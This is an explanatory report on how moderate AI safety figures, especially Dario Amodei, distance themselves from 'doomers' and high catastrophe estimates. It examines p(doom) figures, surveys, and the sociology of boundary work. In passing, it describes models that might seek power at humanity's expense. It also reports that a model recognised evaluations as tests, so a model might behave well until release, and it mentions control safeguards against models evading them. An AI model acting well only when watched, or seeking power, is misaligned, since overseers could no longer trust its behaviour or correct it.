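# How moderate AI safety figures distance themselves from high catastrophe estimates, and what it achieves

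## Catastrophe estimates, moderates and radicals

A catastrophe estimate is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will lead to human extinction or some other very bad outcome. AI researchers usually call it p(doom), half-joking shorthand for "the probability of doom". Interviewers now ask company heads, academics and campaigners for their estimates. An answer of 95% makes the speaker sound like someone who wants AI development stopped, while 5% makes them sound like someone the industry can work with.

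Many people who want safeguards on advanced AI, such as disclosure rules, testing before release, outside audits or limits on the pace of development, take care to distance themselves publicly from people who give high estimates of catastrophe. They give modest estimates, emphasise the benefits of AI, or criticise "doomers", a mostly hostile name for people who think AI catastrophe likely, which opponents often apply to anyone who warns of it. Defenders of this distancing think it helps moderates get a hearing from politicians and engineers who would otherwise stop listening. Critics think it concedes the argument to people who want no safeguards at all, and divides those who do want them. Much of the disagreement involves the estimates themselves.

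### What the number refers to

"Doom" covers several different futures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes four outcomes: a catastrophe from which civilisation recovers; irreversible collapse; permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose meaningful influence over their future and any means of regaining it; and extinction, in which every human dies. Disempowerment could happen gradually, without a disaster to start it.

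Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a collection of public estimates, distinguishes at least four questions behind the figures: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. Speakers rarely say which of these they mean. They often leave out the time period too, as PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* warns. Some estimates also carry a condition, such as "if we build superintelligence" or "if nobody regulates it", that headlines tend to omit.

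An invented example shows how far one set of beliefs can stretch. Take a researcher who is thinking about some fixed period and who believes that:

- powerful AI arrives within the period with probability 70%;
- if it arrives, there is a 20% chance that people lose control of it;
- if it arrives, there is also a separate 15% chance of some other disaster, which never overlaps with loss of control and always leaves survivors;
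- half of the losses of control end in extinction.

Her probability of extinction is 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.07, or 7%. Her probability of losing control is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14, or 14%. Her probability of a very bad outcome of either kind is 0.70 × (0.20 + 0.15) = 0.245, or about 25%. If the interviewer asks her to assume that powerful AI arrives, the 0.70 no longer applies and the last figure becomes 35%.

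Each of these is a truthful answer to "what is your p(doom)?". She can tell a committee of legislators 7% and a rally 35% without changing her mind. So a moderate can use a low number to distance herself from the radicals even if she believes the same thing they do, or at least something closer to it than the number suggests.

Real forecasts vary as much as the invented ones. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts estimated, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. Assuming AI progress stays slow, the median estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress by 2030, they were 1%, 5% and 10%. The highest figure is 125 times the lowest, even though the panel and the definition of catastrophe stayed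 the same. The definition also matters, because it includes catastrophes far short of human extinction but excludes a permanent loss of control that kills no one.

A catastrophe estimate with an end date can be converted into a yearly risk. A probability *P* of disaster over 75 years corresponds to a constant yearly risk *p* where 1 − *P* = (1 − *p*)^75. Globaia applies this to a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%. Those come to roughly 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,500 a year. For comparison, Globaia cites a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the failure of a single existing dam. Most of the famous estimates have no end date, so they can't be compared this way.

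### The spread of public estimates

The best-known estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe range from almost zero to almost certain. Several circulated again in September 2026, when warnings from AI company staff drew wide attention and journalists sought other people's estimates. Axios collected some in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman added two high estimates from researchers and recorded the conditions attached to them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists a figure at the bottom of the range for Yann LeCun, the AI pioneer who founded AMI Labs.

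| Who | Estimate | Of what | Period or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom", not further defined | none quoted | Axios |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reported) | extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | about 50% | extinction | none quoted | Klainerman |
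| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things going "really, really badly" | none quoted | Axios |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | about 20% | "doom", not further defined | none quoted | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | extinction | none quoted | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | extinction | within the next decade | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | below 0.01% | "doom", not further defined | none quoted | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

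The table's second column is misleading on its own. Amodei's 25% looks more than twice as pessimistic as Hubinger's 10%, but Hubinger's figure is a minimum and covers only extinction within ten years. The invented researcher above gives 25% for a very bad outcome and 7% for extinction, so somebody with Hubinger's number could easily be more worried than somebody with Amodei's. Williams's 70% is a forecast of what happens if nobody acts, so it is compatible with considerable hope about what would happen if somebody did.

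The precision of these estimates also deserves little trust. Yampolskiy's estimate appears as 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% in different places. Taken literally, humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe is a hundred times smaller at 99.99% than at 99%, yet nobody seems to treat these figures as different opinions. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", which presumably applies to his own estimates too.

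Older lists of estimates can mislead when they omit the question each number answered. *The AI Risk Spectrum* places Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known of the pessimists, above 95%, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, above 80%. It lists the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%. That figure comes from his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, which gave several estimates. The 46% was for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future, by whatever route, within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for most humans dying within those ten years. Yoshua Bengio's much-quoted 20% also dates from 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his wording, a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic",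 which is not an estimate of extinction.

### What surveys add

Famous people don't represent their field well. The most-cited attempt at a better sample is now dated. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. One question asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which combines two outcomes that other people treat separately. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority with very high estimates pulls the mean above the median, and newspapers can report either figure.

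Grace and her colleagues put different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups. A version with a limit of 100 years also had a median of 5%. A version that counted only catastrophes arising from human inability to control AI had a median of 10%. These medians are inconsistent, because a narrower class of events cannot be more probable than the wider class that contains it. Since the groups were large, the most likely explanation is that respondents were reacting to the wording and had no settled probability in mind. Their answers are good evidence that many AI researchers do not dismiss the risk, but they are a weak measure of its size.

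A second criticism concerns who ran the survey and how. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the questions took a "doomer" perspective. Grace has since answered a related worry, that frightened researchers were more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she points out that the invitation never mentioned risk, that 15% of the people contacted responded, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. A sceptic might find that last result hard to dismiss without doubting the question itself, as Dietterich does. The survey was repeated in December 2024, and according to Globaia the median had doubled to 10%.

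*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by a team at University College London, asked a different question and gave a very different impression. Co-author Ananya Karanam summarised the result for general readers in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which contrasts the headlines about "doomers" with the finding that most of the researchers are not preoccupied with an existential threat. Grace notes that only 4% of those invited responded. Even taken at face value, the two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction 5% likely when asked and still name misinformation or job losses when asked what worries her.

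One proposed explanation for why experts' estimates differ so much is that some experts know little about AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI professionals and found two clusters of belief. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and expected to be able to switch off a misbehaving system. People in the second saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop drives such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety ideas. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will pursue common sub-goals, such as staying in operation.

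The evidence is thin that some people worry less about AI catastrophe because they haven't read about AI safety. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, where people both know the vocabulary and share the concern. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried. The much larger 2023 survey is evidence that lack of reading doesn't explain the difference, since its median was the same among people who had hardly considered the matter.

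Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to find where guests on the Lex Fridman podcast diverged in their arguments about AI, sorting each premise into fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value. On existential risk, the two sides seldom disputed present facts and did not differ much in values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what today's systems can do, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people will be able to recover from failures. Podcast guests are not a random sample, but if the dispute is mostly about forecasts and mechanisms, moderates and radicals can debate it on the merits, and people who distance themselves with a label like "doomer" can avoid that debate.

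### The sentence they both signed

In 2023 the two groups were still willing to sign the same statements. That March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. It gathered over 30,000 signatures. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recount in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that it also drew sharp criticism from researchers who thought it neglected the harms AI was already doing. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

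Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei signed the extinction statement, as did Hinton and Bengio, though the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader from Meta had. Yudkowsky also signed, but he and his colleague Nate Soares later wrote that they had thought it an understatement. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble as saying that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, an obstacle the organisers hoped to remove by keeping the statement short.

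All these people could sign the sentence because it left out what they disagreed about. It gave no probability or date, and "mitigating" could mean either a testing requirement or an international ban. Once governments began to ask what to do, the signatories had to supply these details, and their answers differed.

In this report, a moderate takes catastrophic AI risk seriously but gives lower estimates, or asks for milder and narrower measures, than radicals do. A radical thinks catastrophe is likely by default, or asks for drastic measures such as a halt to frontier development. The labels are relative and don't imply that either side is right. A person's estimate and proposals also don't always fit the same label. For example, someone can give a high estimate and ask for modest rules, or give a low one and conclude that even 5% justifies a halt. LeCun is neither, because he thinks worry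 about catastrophic AI risk is misplaced. Bristow and colleagues warn against sorting everyone in AI into two camps, partly because doing so feeds the conflict, and their warning applies to these labels too.

### Two ideas from sociology

Distancing is much older than AI, and sociologists call one form of it boundary work. In his 1983 paper *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists separate science from non-science when authority, money or independence depends on it, rather than the philosophers' question of what truly separates the two. He defined boundary work as attributing selected qualities to science, its methods, its values or the people who do it in order to mark off some other activity as non-science.

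Gieryn's Victorian example is the physicist John Tyndall, who presented science as practical and grounded in experiment when arguing against the clergy, but as theoretical and disinterested when arguing against engineers, who had the better claim to practicality. Both descriptions were partly true, and Tyndall chose between them according to his rival. Gieryn also described expulsion, in which insiders deny the title of scientist to competitors who claim it, as anatomists in Edinburgh did to the phrenologists.

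Sociologists now use "boundary work" more broadly, for the ways any group separates its credible members from those it presents as not credible. Someone who gives a low catastrophe estimate does boundary work if they add that the higher estimates come from cranks, or from people in the grip of something like a religion. The low estimate alone doesn't count, since the speaker may simply believe it. The phrenologists were wrong, but the anatomists' effort to exclude them would have looked much the same had they been right, so successfully excluding a group proves nothing about the merits of its views.

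The other idea is the radical flank effect, which is the effect of a movement's radicals on support for its moderates. It is positive if the moderates gain support, and negative if the radicals discredit the whole cause and the moderates lose support too. Jo Freeman's 1975 book *The Politics of Women's Liberation* described a "radical flank" in the women's movement, next to which other feminist organisations could appear respectable. Herbert Haines turned her remark into an empirical question.

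In a 1984 paper, Haines tracked the outside income of American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Haines found that moderate groups' outside income grew, with strong growth in the later 1960s as black militancy increased, although many observers had assumed that urban riots and the rise of Black Power frightened white donors away. The National Urban League, among the most moderate groups, did particularly well. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality, which had turned radical, lost support. Haines concluded that the radicals had made foundations, companies and government keener to fund a respectable alternative.

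Other things also changed in those years, including federal spending on poverty, and annual income figures cannot fully separate the causes; later researchers have turned to experiments. Some moderate leaders also publicly denounced the radicals, as Roy Wilkins of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People did with Black Power in 1966. Haines's figures show that moderates gained income while radicals were active, but not whether such denunciations helped or whether the money would have come anyway.

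It is also unclear whether distancing helps moderates in AI safety get a hearing or weakens their case. They may benefit from Yudkowsky's more radical position whether or not they criticise him, and criticising him may make the public less willing to believe that the danger is real, an effect absent from the civil rights accounts.

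## How company leaders separate themselves from "doomers"

Several heads of leading AI companies have said publicly that AI could end in catastrophe, and they are building it anyway. Investors and rival executives accuse them of frightening the public, while radicals ask why they don't stop. To keep talking about the danger without sounding like doomers, they give the chance of a good outcome instead of the chance of a catastrophe, reject the label, put the benefits first, choose milder words for the danger, or criticise radicals without naming them.

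Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done all of these. Most of the evidence comes from him because he has also explained his reasons in two long essays and several interviews.

### Turning 25% into 75%

At an Axios conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he said he really hated the term, but gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well".

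A 25% chance that things go very badly leaves a 75% chance that they don't, and that 75% has to include mixed and disappointing futures as well as wonderful ones. Amodei's two figures add up to 100%, so they leave no room for the middle. Yet in July 2025 he had told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), that there was perhaps a 20 or 25% chance that AI models would stop improving within two years. If futures in which AI disappoints and life carries on much as before have a probability of only 10%, the chance of things going very well falls to 65%. It would be unfair to hold Amodei to the arithmetic of an answer he gave on stage, but a 25% chance of disaster doesn't imply a 75% chance that things go very well.

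After his company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, Elon Musk similarly said of AI, "Most likely it'll be good." He added that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

News coverage tends to leave out the reassuring half of such answers. Axios put Amodei's 25% in its headline, and when it returned to the subject in September 2026, it repeated the 25% without the 75%.

Amodei also complained to Kantrowitz about critics who hear "5 or 10%" and conclude that the companies are rolling dice. He described AI development as a game with many steps, in which a company builds a somewhat stronger model, tests it more intensively than the last one, and takes more drastic action if safety work falls behind. He has a point, since a company can stop between models. But the risks still accumulate. If five generations of models each carry a 5.6% chance of catastrophe, the combined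 chance is about 25% (1 − 0.944^5 ≈ 0.25). Having many steps only helps if somebody stops at a dangerous one, and radicals doubt that anybody will.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (January 2026) restated the risk without a number, writing that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. That phrase could also describe a 75% chance of success, which leaves a 25% chance of failure.

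### Rejecting the label

"I get very angry when people call me a doomer," Amodei told Kantrowitz in the interview of 30 July 2025. He explained that his father died in 2006 after a long illness, and that within three or four years the cure rate for that illness rose from 50% to roughly 95%. Amodei went into biology partly because of that death, and then into AI because he thought biology's problems were too complex for human researchers alone. He therefore resents the suggestion that he doesn't understand the harm that delay causes. He said that some of the people on Twitter who cheer for acceleration have no humanistic sense of what the technology could do.

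Most of the people who called Amodei a doomer thought he was too worried. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, described the outburst as part of a quarrel with the head of Nvidia, the chip maker. Kantrowitz had asked Amodei about an accusation he attributed to Huang, that Amodei believes only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry. Amodei called it an outrageous lie. Nvidia then told Fortune that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would make AI less safe. Amodei's insistence that he is no doomer does not answer that complaint, which is about regulation, since Nvidia could have said the same of someone who thought extinction almost impossible but still wanted the rules.

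Amodei also took "doomer" as an accusation about policy. He imagined his critics saying "This guy's a doomer, he wants to slow things down", and answered that he was warning about the risks so that nobody would have to slow down. Even then, he said he would want to "slow down a lot" if models advanced by a few years while the techniques for controlling them stayed where they were. He had been angry when people said he wanted a slowdown, but by September 2026 he was saying "We need to slow down", as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported.

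### Putting the benefits first

Amodei had made his most ambitious attempt to show that he is no pessimist before that interview, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes what AI could do for the world if everything went right. He began by noting that people sometimes took him for a "doomer" because he talked so much about risk. He said he concentrated on the risks because they were the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future. Most of the essay covers health, the mind, poverty, peace and work. He thought, for example, that AI could speed up discovery of major biological techniques, such as gene editing, tenfold or more.

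Before any of that he gave four reasons why he and Anthropic had said so little about benefits:

- **Leverage.** Market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while the size of the risks depends on what people do, so talking about the risks can change more.
- **Propaganda.** A company that praises its own product can sound like a propagandist, or as if it wants to distract people from the downsides.
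- **Grandiosity.** Many people who warn about AI, and many company leaders too, talk like prophets leading their people to salvation.
- **Science fiction.** Talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes the claims seem unreal, and puts most people off.

He wrote the essay anyway because he thought people need something to fight for. He said that fear is one motivator, but "we need hope as well".

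The first of these reasons is about what talking about AI can change in the world, while the others are about how the speaker comes across. In January 2026 he used two of those others again, this time against doomers, saying they sound like religious believers or science fiction writers. He had made the same complaints in 2024 about people who promote AI, so he seems to dislike the style whoever uses it. That is some evidence against the suspicion that he invented the complaint to discredit his critics.

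He can also put the benefits first within a single answer. In early 2025, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked him about jobs at the event published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Amodei started with biology, saying that if AI could help cure cancer, Alzheimer's and depression, the world would be much better whatever happened to employment. He then said that AI would eventually be able to do everything people can do. When Froman remarked that this wasn't a very optimistic picture, Amodei said he was "actually not that pessimistic", but that there was maybe not much room for error.

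By August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker had argued that Amodei's warnings had helped turn the public against AI, and that he should advocate more positively for his own industry. Amodei replied on X on 15 August that his messaging had been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits", as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist*. He cited *Machines of Loving Grace* as evidence (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*).

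After defending his record of talking about AI's benefits, he said that doing so doesn't work. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that "AI will cure cancer" had become a cliché that most people found deceptive, and that only "actually curing cancer" would win them over. He attributed the public's hostility to a decades-old distrust of companies and governments. Constantin cites Pew Research Center surveys in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Long-standing distrust doesn't by itself explain a recent rise of 13 points, but it might in combination with a new and very visible product.

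Commercial motives are hard to rule out. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that its backers expected to value it at $2 trillion, and Amodei had already softened one of his best-known warnings. In 2025 he repeatedly said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In May 2026, appearing beside the head of JPMorgan Chase, he instead discussed the Jevons paradox, the 19th-century observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, because cheaper power increased demand. He suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people will expand the other 10%. He added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might still cause a "big disruption".

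Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, saw two possible explanations for Amodei's softer message about jobs. Either he had changed his mind, or his gloomier framing had become too damaging for a company in a lawsuit with the Pentagon. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI had changed his message in the same way while both companies prepared to go public. But Amodei's August post took the opposite approach to risk more generally. He promised to keep discussing it honestly, and thought that for public trust this was "no worse than" ignoring or distracting from the risks, and possibly better.

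### Choosing milder words

*The Adolescence of Technology* divides the dangers of AI into five categories, the first of which is "autonomy risks". Amodei explains it with a thought experiment in which a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He asks whether it would be hostile and whether it could dominate the world by force. Most people would call such an outcome an AI takeover, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought the softer term gave unwilling readers an easy way out.

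The heading is milder than the text below it, where Amodei writes about models that might exterminate humanity because humans eat animals, or because the models have concluded that they are in a video game and must defeat all the other players. Only someone who skims the headings could think he is discussing a software fault.

His vocabulary separates him from people who market AI as well as from doomers. He writes "powerful AI" where others write "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and he told Kantrowitz that "AGI" and "superintelligence" were meaningless terms that sounded like marketing.

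Amodei's effort to separate himself from "doomers" made little difference to the coverage of his essay. Axios, which saw the essay before publication, called it "Anthropic's warning to the world" in its headline. Its *Behind the Curtain* column opened with the danger of civilisation-scale damage and then listed the starkest passages, though it also noted that Amodei "insists he's optimistic".

### "Avoid doomerism"

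Amodei criticises the radicals at the start of *The Adolescence of Technology*, before he describes any risks. He gives three rules for discussing danger: avoid doomerism, acknowledge uncertainty, and intervene as surgically as possible.

Amodei defines doomerism narrowly as the belief that doom is inevitable, a belief he calls both false and self-fulfilling. He also uses the term more broadly for thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious way". In a footnote, he compares this with his earlier warning against treating AI's benefits as a prophecy of salvation, and says that prophecies of both kinds are unhelpful for confronting the real world.

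Neither part of the definition includes a probability. The broad part counts somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and preaches about it as a doomer, but not somebody who puts it at 90% and argues for it drily. The narrow part excludes many of the people readers are likely to think of as doomers. Anyone who campaigns for a halt to AI development presumably believes that a halt would help, so they think doom is likely if development continues, but not inevitable.

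It seems to Amodei that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensationalist social media accounts. They used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this was clearly bound to provoke a backlash and leave the issue polarised and gridlocked. By 2025 and 2026, AI's opportunities rather than its risks were driving many political decisions, even though real danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

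Amodei's description of doomers is hard to check because he doesn't say whom he means. He might have in mind the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, or Eliezer Yudkowsky, or anonymous accounts that few legislators ever saw. He presumably doesn't mean the extinction statement of May 2023, since he signed it. He does name people elsewhere in the essay. One footnote cites Yann LeCun as someone who thinks AI models have nowhere to get dangerous impulses from, and another calls the computer scientist Bill Joy too pessimistic while admiring his compassion. One critic, Harlan Stewart, complained that leaving the doomers unnamed lets Amodei deny having meant anyone in particular.

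Amodei's essay also contains a second possible explanation for the backlash. Near the end, he writes that there is so much money in AI, "literally trillions of dollars per year", that even the simplest safety measures struggle. He complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even Anthropic's own mild proposals. If that much money is enough to defeat the most careful advocates, it is unclear how much extra harm the careless ones did. The money and the doomers' tone could both have contributed, but Amodei offers no evidence for how much of the blame belongs to the tone. He also writes in another footnote that the public, unlike policymakers, still seems very concerned about AI risks, which suggests that the doomers' language did not turn most of the public away from the subject.

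Another footnote presents Anthropic as having "cautiously advocated for a judicious and evidence-based approach" both when talk of risk was popular and now that it is unpopular.

His second rule is to acknowledge uncertainty. AI may advance more slowly than he expects, the risks may not materialise, and there may be others he hasn't considered. He writes that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", though he adds in a footnote that he has grown more confident over time that AI will surpass people at everything. The disclaimer seems inconsistent with the 25% he gave on stage four months earlier, but it does fit his dislike of the question.

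The third rule, to intervene surgically, concerns government. Amodei thinks companies should obviously take voluntary measures, and that governments will have to act "to some extent". But he cautions that laws can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and might be right, and that they often backfire, particularly when technology is changing quickly. He therefore wants rules to be simple and impose no more burden than necessary. His example, again in a footnote, is export controls on chips, which he says "appear to mostly just work". The choice is revealing because these controls fall mainly on chip makers and foreign buyers, and hardly at all on American AI developers. He warns that the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake "simply leads to backlash".

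He sees a "decent chance" that the world will eventually need much stronger action, but only if there is stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than existed in January 2026 and enough detail about the danger to write rules that might address it. Until then, he wants limited rules while people find out whether there is a case for more. In the last footnote to the passage, he says the search for evidence must be honest enough to turn up a lack of danger too, and he offers model cards, in which companies disclose how their models behave, as an attempt at such honesty.

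This is stricter than the condition he gave Kantrowitz six months earlier, when he said he would want to slow down if capabilities ran well ahead of the means of control. In the essay, he also requires evidence that the danger is imminent. Such a rule works well only if danger gives clear warning. Radicals and moderates disagree about whether the evidence will arrive in time, and Amodei's own account of autonomy risks gives some reason for doubt. He writes that training may contain a vast number of hidden traps, some of which may become evident only "when it is too late". He also reports that the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's tests as tests, so a model with bad intentions might behave well until its release. This is partly why he calls for better ways of looking inside models.

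Amodei does argue with the radicals' reasoning as well as their manner. As he presents it, their case starts from the fact that companies train models on a great variety of tasks. Power helps with nearly all of them, so a model may learn to seek power in general, and then seek it in the real world at humanity's expense. He thinks this mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. In his view it assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the human writing they learn from. (Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals makes no difference.)

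He then accepts what he calls a more moderate version of the same worry. In his view, models behave strangely for many reasons, some of that behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and in a very capable system it could endanger everyone. He denies that this is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but he thinks it is a real risk. So he disagrees with the radicals about the probability of this one danger, although his opening attack on doomerism is about something else.

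### Altman, Hassabis and Pichai

Altman has changed his tone more than Amodei has. In a 2015 blog post he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 he signed the extinction statement. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) described his 2025 post "A Gentle Singularity" as claiming that AI is all upside. In an April 2026 post he called on people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* noted that he and his fellow executives had talked about AI in existential terms for a decade, and that the post calling for calm used some of the same language. He also had a reason beyond business to want calm, since police were investigating a reported shooting near his home that month.

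Altman also rejects the doomer label, but when talking about jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that he said in December 2025 that he was "not a long-term jobs doomer", and Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* reported a later post in which he argued against "jobs doomerism". He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also published a note on the company's future that promised advanced AI would benefit all of humanity, according to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

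Altman still sometimes warns about AI. At India's AI summit in February 2026, he urged caution about superintelligent AI and said the biggest risks were still unknown, according to *Sam Altman Urges Caution On Superintelligent AI* (Kumaresan, 2026). *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by late July he believed the singularity, the point at which AI progress outruns human understanding, had arrived. None of these statements includes a probability. He distances himself from "doomers" through his tone, which varies with the occasion.

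His colleague Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, is blunter. In April 2026, according to Gizmodo, he divided people into those who think AI will inevitably bring abundance and doomers with a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". Amodei puts himself between two extremes, but Lehane's division has no middle category, so someone who thinks catastrophe is 10% likely and wants outside audits would have to be placed in one group or the other.

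Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also signed the 2023 statement. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* criticises him, Altman and Amodei for signing it, since all three now face a public that believed them. Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he had no p(doom) figure because a number would imply precision that nobody has, but that the risk was certainly above zero and probably not negligible. By declining to give a number, he stays out of the table of famous estimates without having to criticise anyone in it.

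Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, does even less to distance himself from "doomers". On the same podcast that year, he said he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", using the radicals' term without objection. He has less need than Amodei to deny being a doomer because he seldom sounds like one.

Of these four, only Amodei has given a number. His 25% is higher than Musk's 20% and Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%, and five times the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The comparison is rough, because "really, really badly" may cover much besides extinction, but judged by the figures alone he is among the more worried.

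That leaves his manner and his demands as the main differences between him and the radicals. He thinks stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped. *The Adolescence of Technology* allows only for a "slight moderation" of the pace, in which export controls hold back rival states and democratic countries use the time to build more carefully. Someone who shared his 25% estimate but thought an enforceable agreement with China was possible could call for a complete halt while agreeing with him about the danger.

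## Moderate researchers and government safety institutes

Heads of AI companies have products to sell and investors to reassure, so listeners can always suspect a commercial motive for their moderation. That suspicion applies less to researchers outside the companies and hardly at all to civil servants. Some researchers ask for small changes because they think companies might agree to them, while officials work within limits that ministers set. In both cases, a mild public statement may be weak evidence of how dangerous the speaker thinks AI is.

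### Working on cheap measures

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to hold even if a model tries to get around them. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he sorts people who worry about extinction from AI by what they work on. Radicals, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaign for costly restrictions on AI development. Moderates look for measures that companies could adopt on a small safety budget, and for ways to increase that budget slightly.

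Neither definition mentions a probability. Shlegeris calls himself a moderate, but he describes AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world". He is excited about many radical projects, has close friends who work on them, and says he does moderate work mostly because he and Redwood are better at it. He is moderate in what he asks for, but he does little of the distancing that Amodei does.

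Shlegeris argues that moderate work encourages clearer thinking than radical work because of its audience. Moderates have to persuade staff at AI companies, who know the technology and how their employers operate. These staff can find the flaws in a weak argument, and they notice bluffing and think less of anyone who does it. Moderates therefore have a strong reason to learn the details. They can also add caveats without losing their listeners, and they expect some of these conversations to change their own minds. Radicals have to persuade policymakers and the public, who mostly know little about AI and have little time for it, so radicals must first get their attention. Shlegeris thinks this rewards slogans and shows of confidence, and pushes radicals into alliances with activists who want the same thing for other reasons.

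Specific requests give the moderate another way to check his thinking. If he asks a company to monitor its models in a certain way, he can see whether the company does it. A radical who wins a politician's sympathy may not find out for years whether it led to anything.

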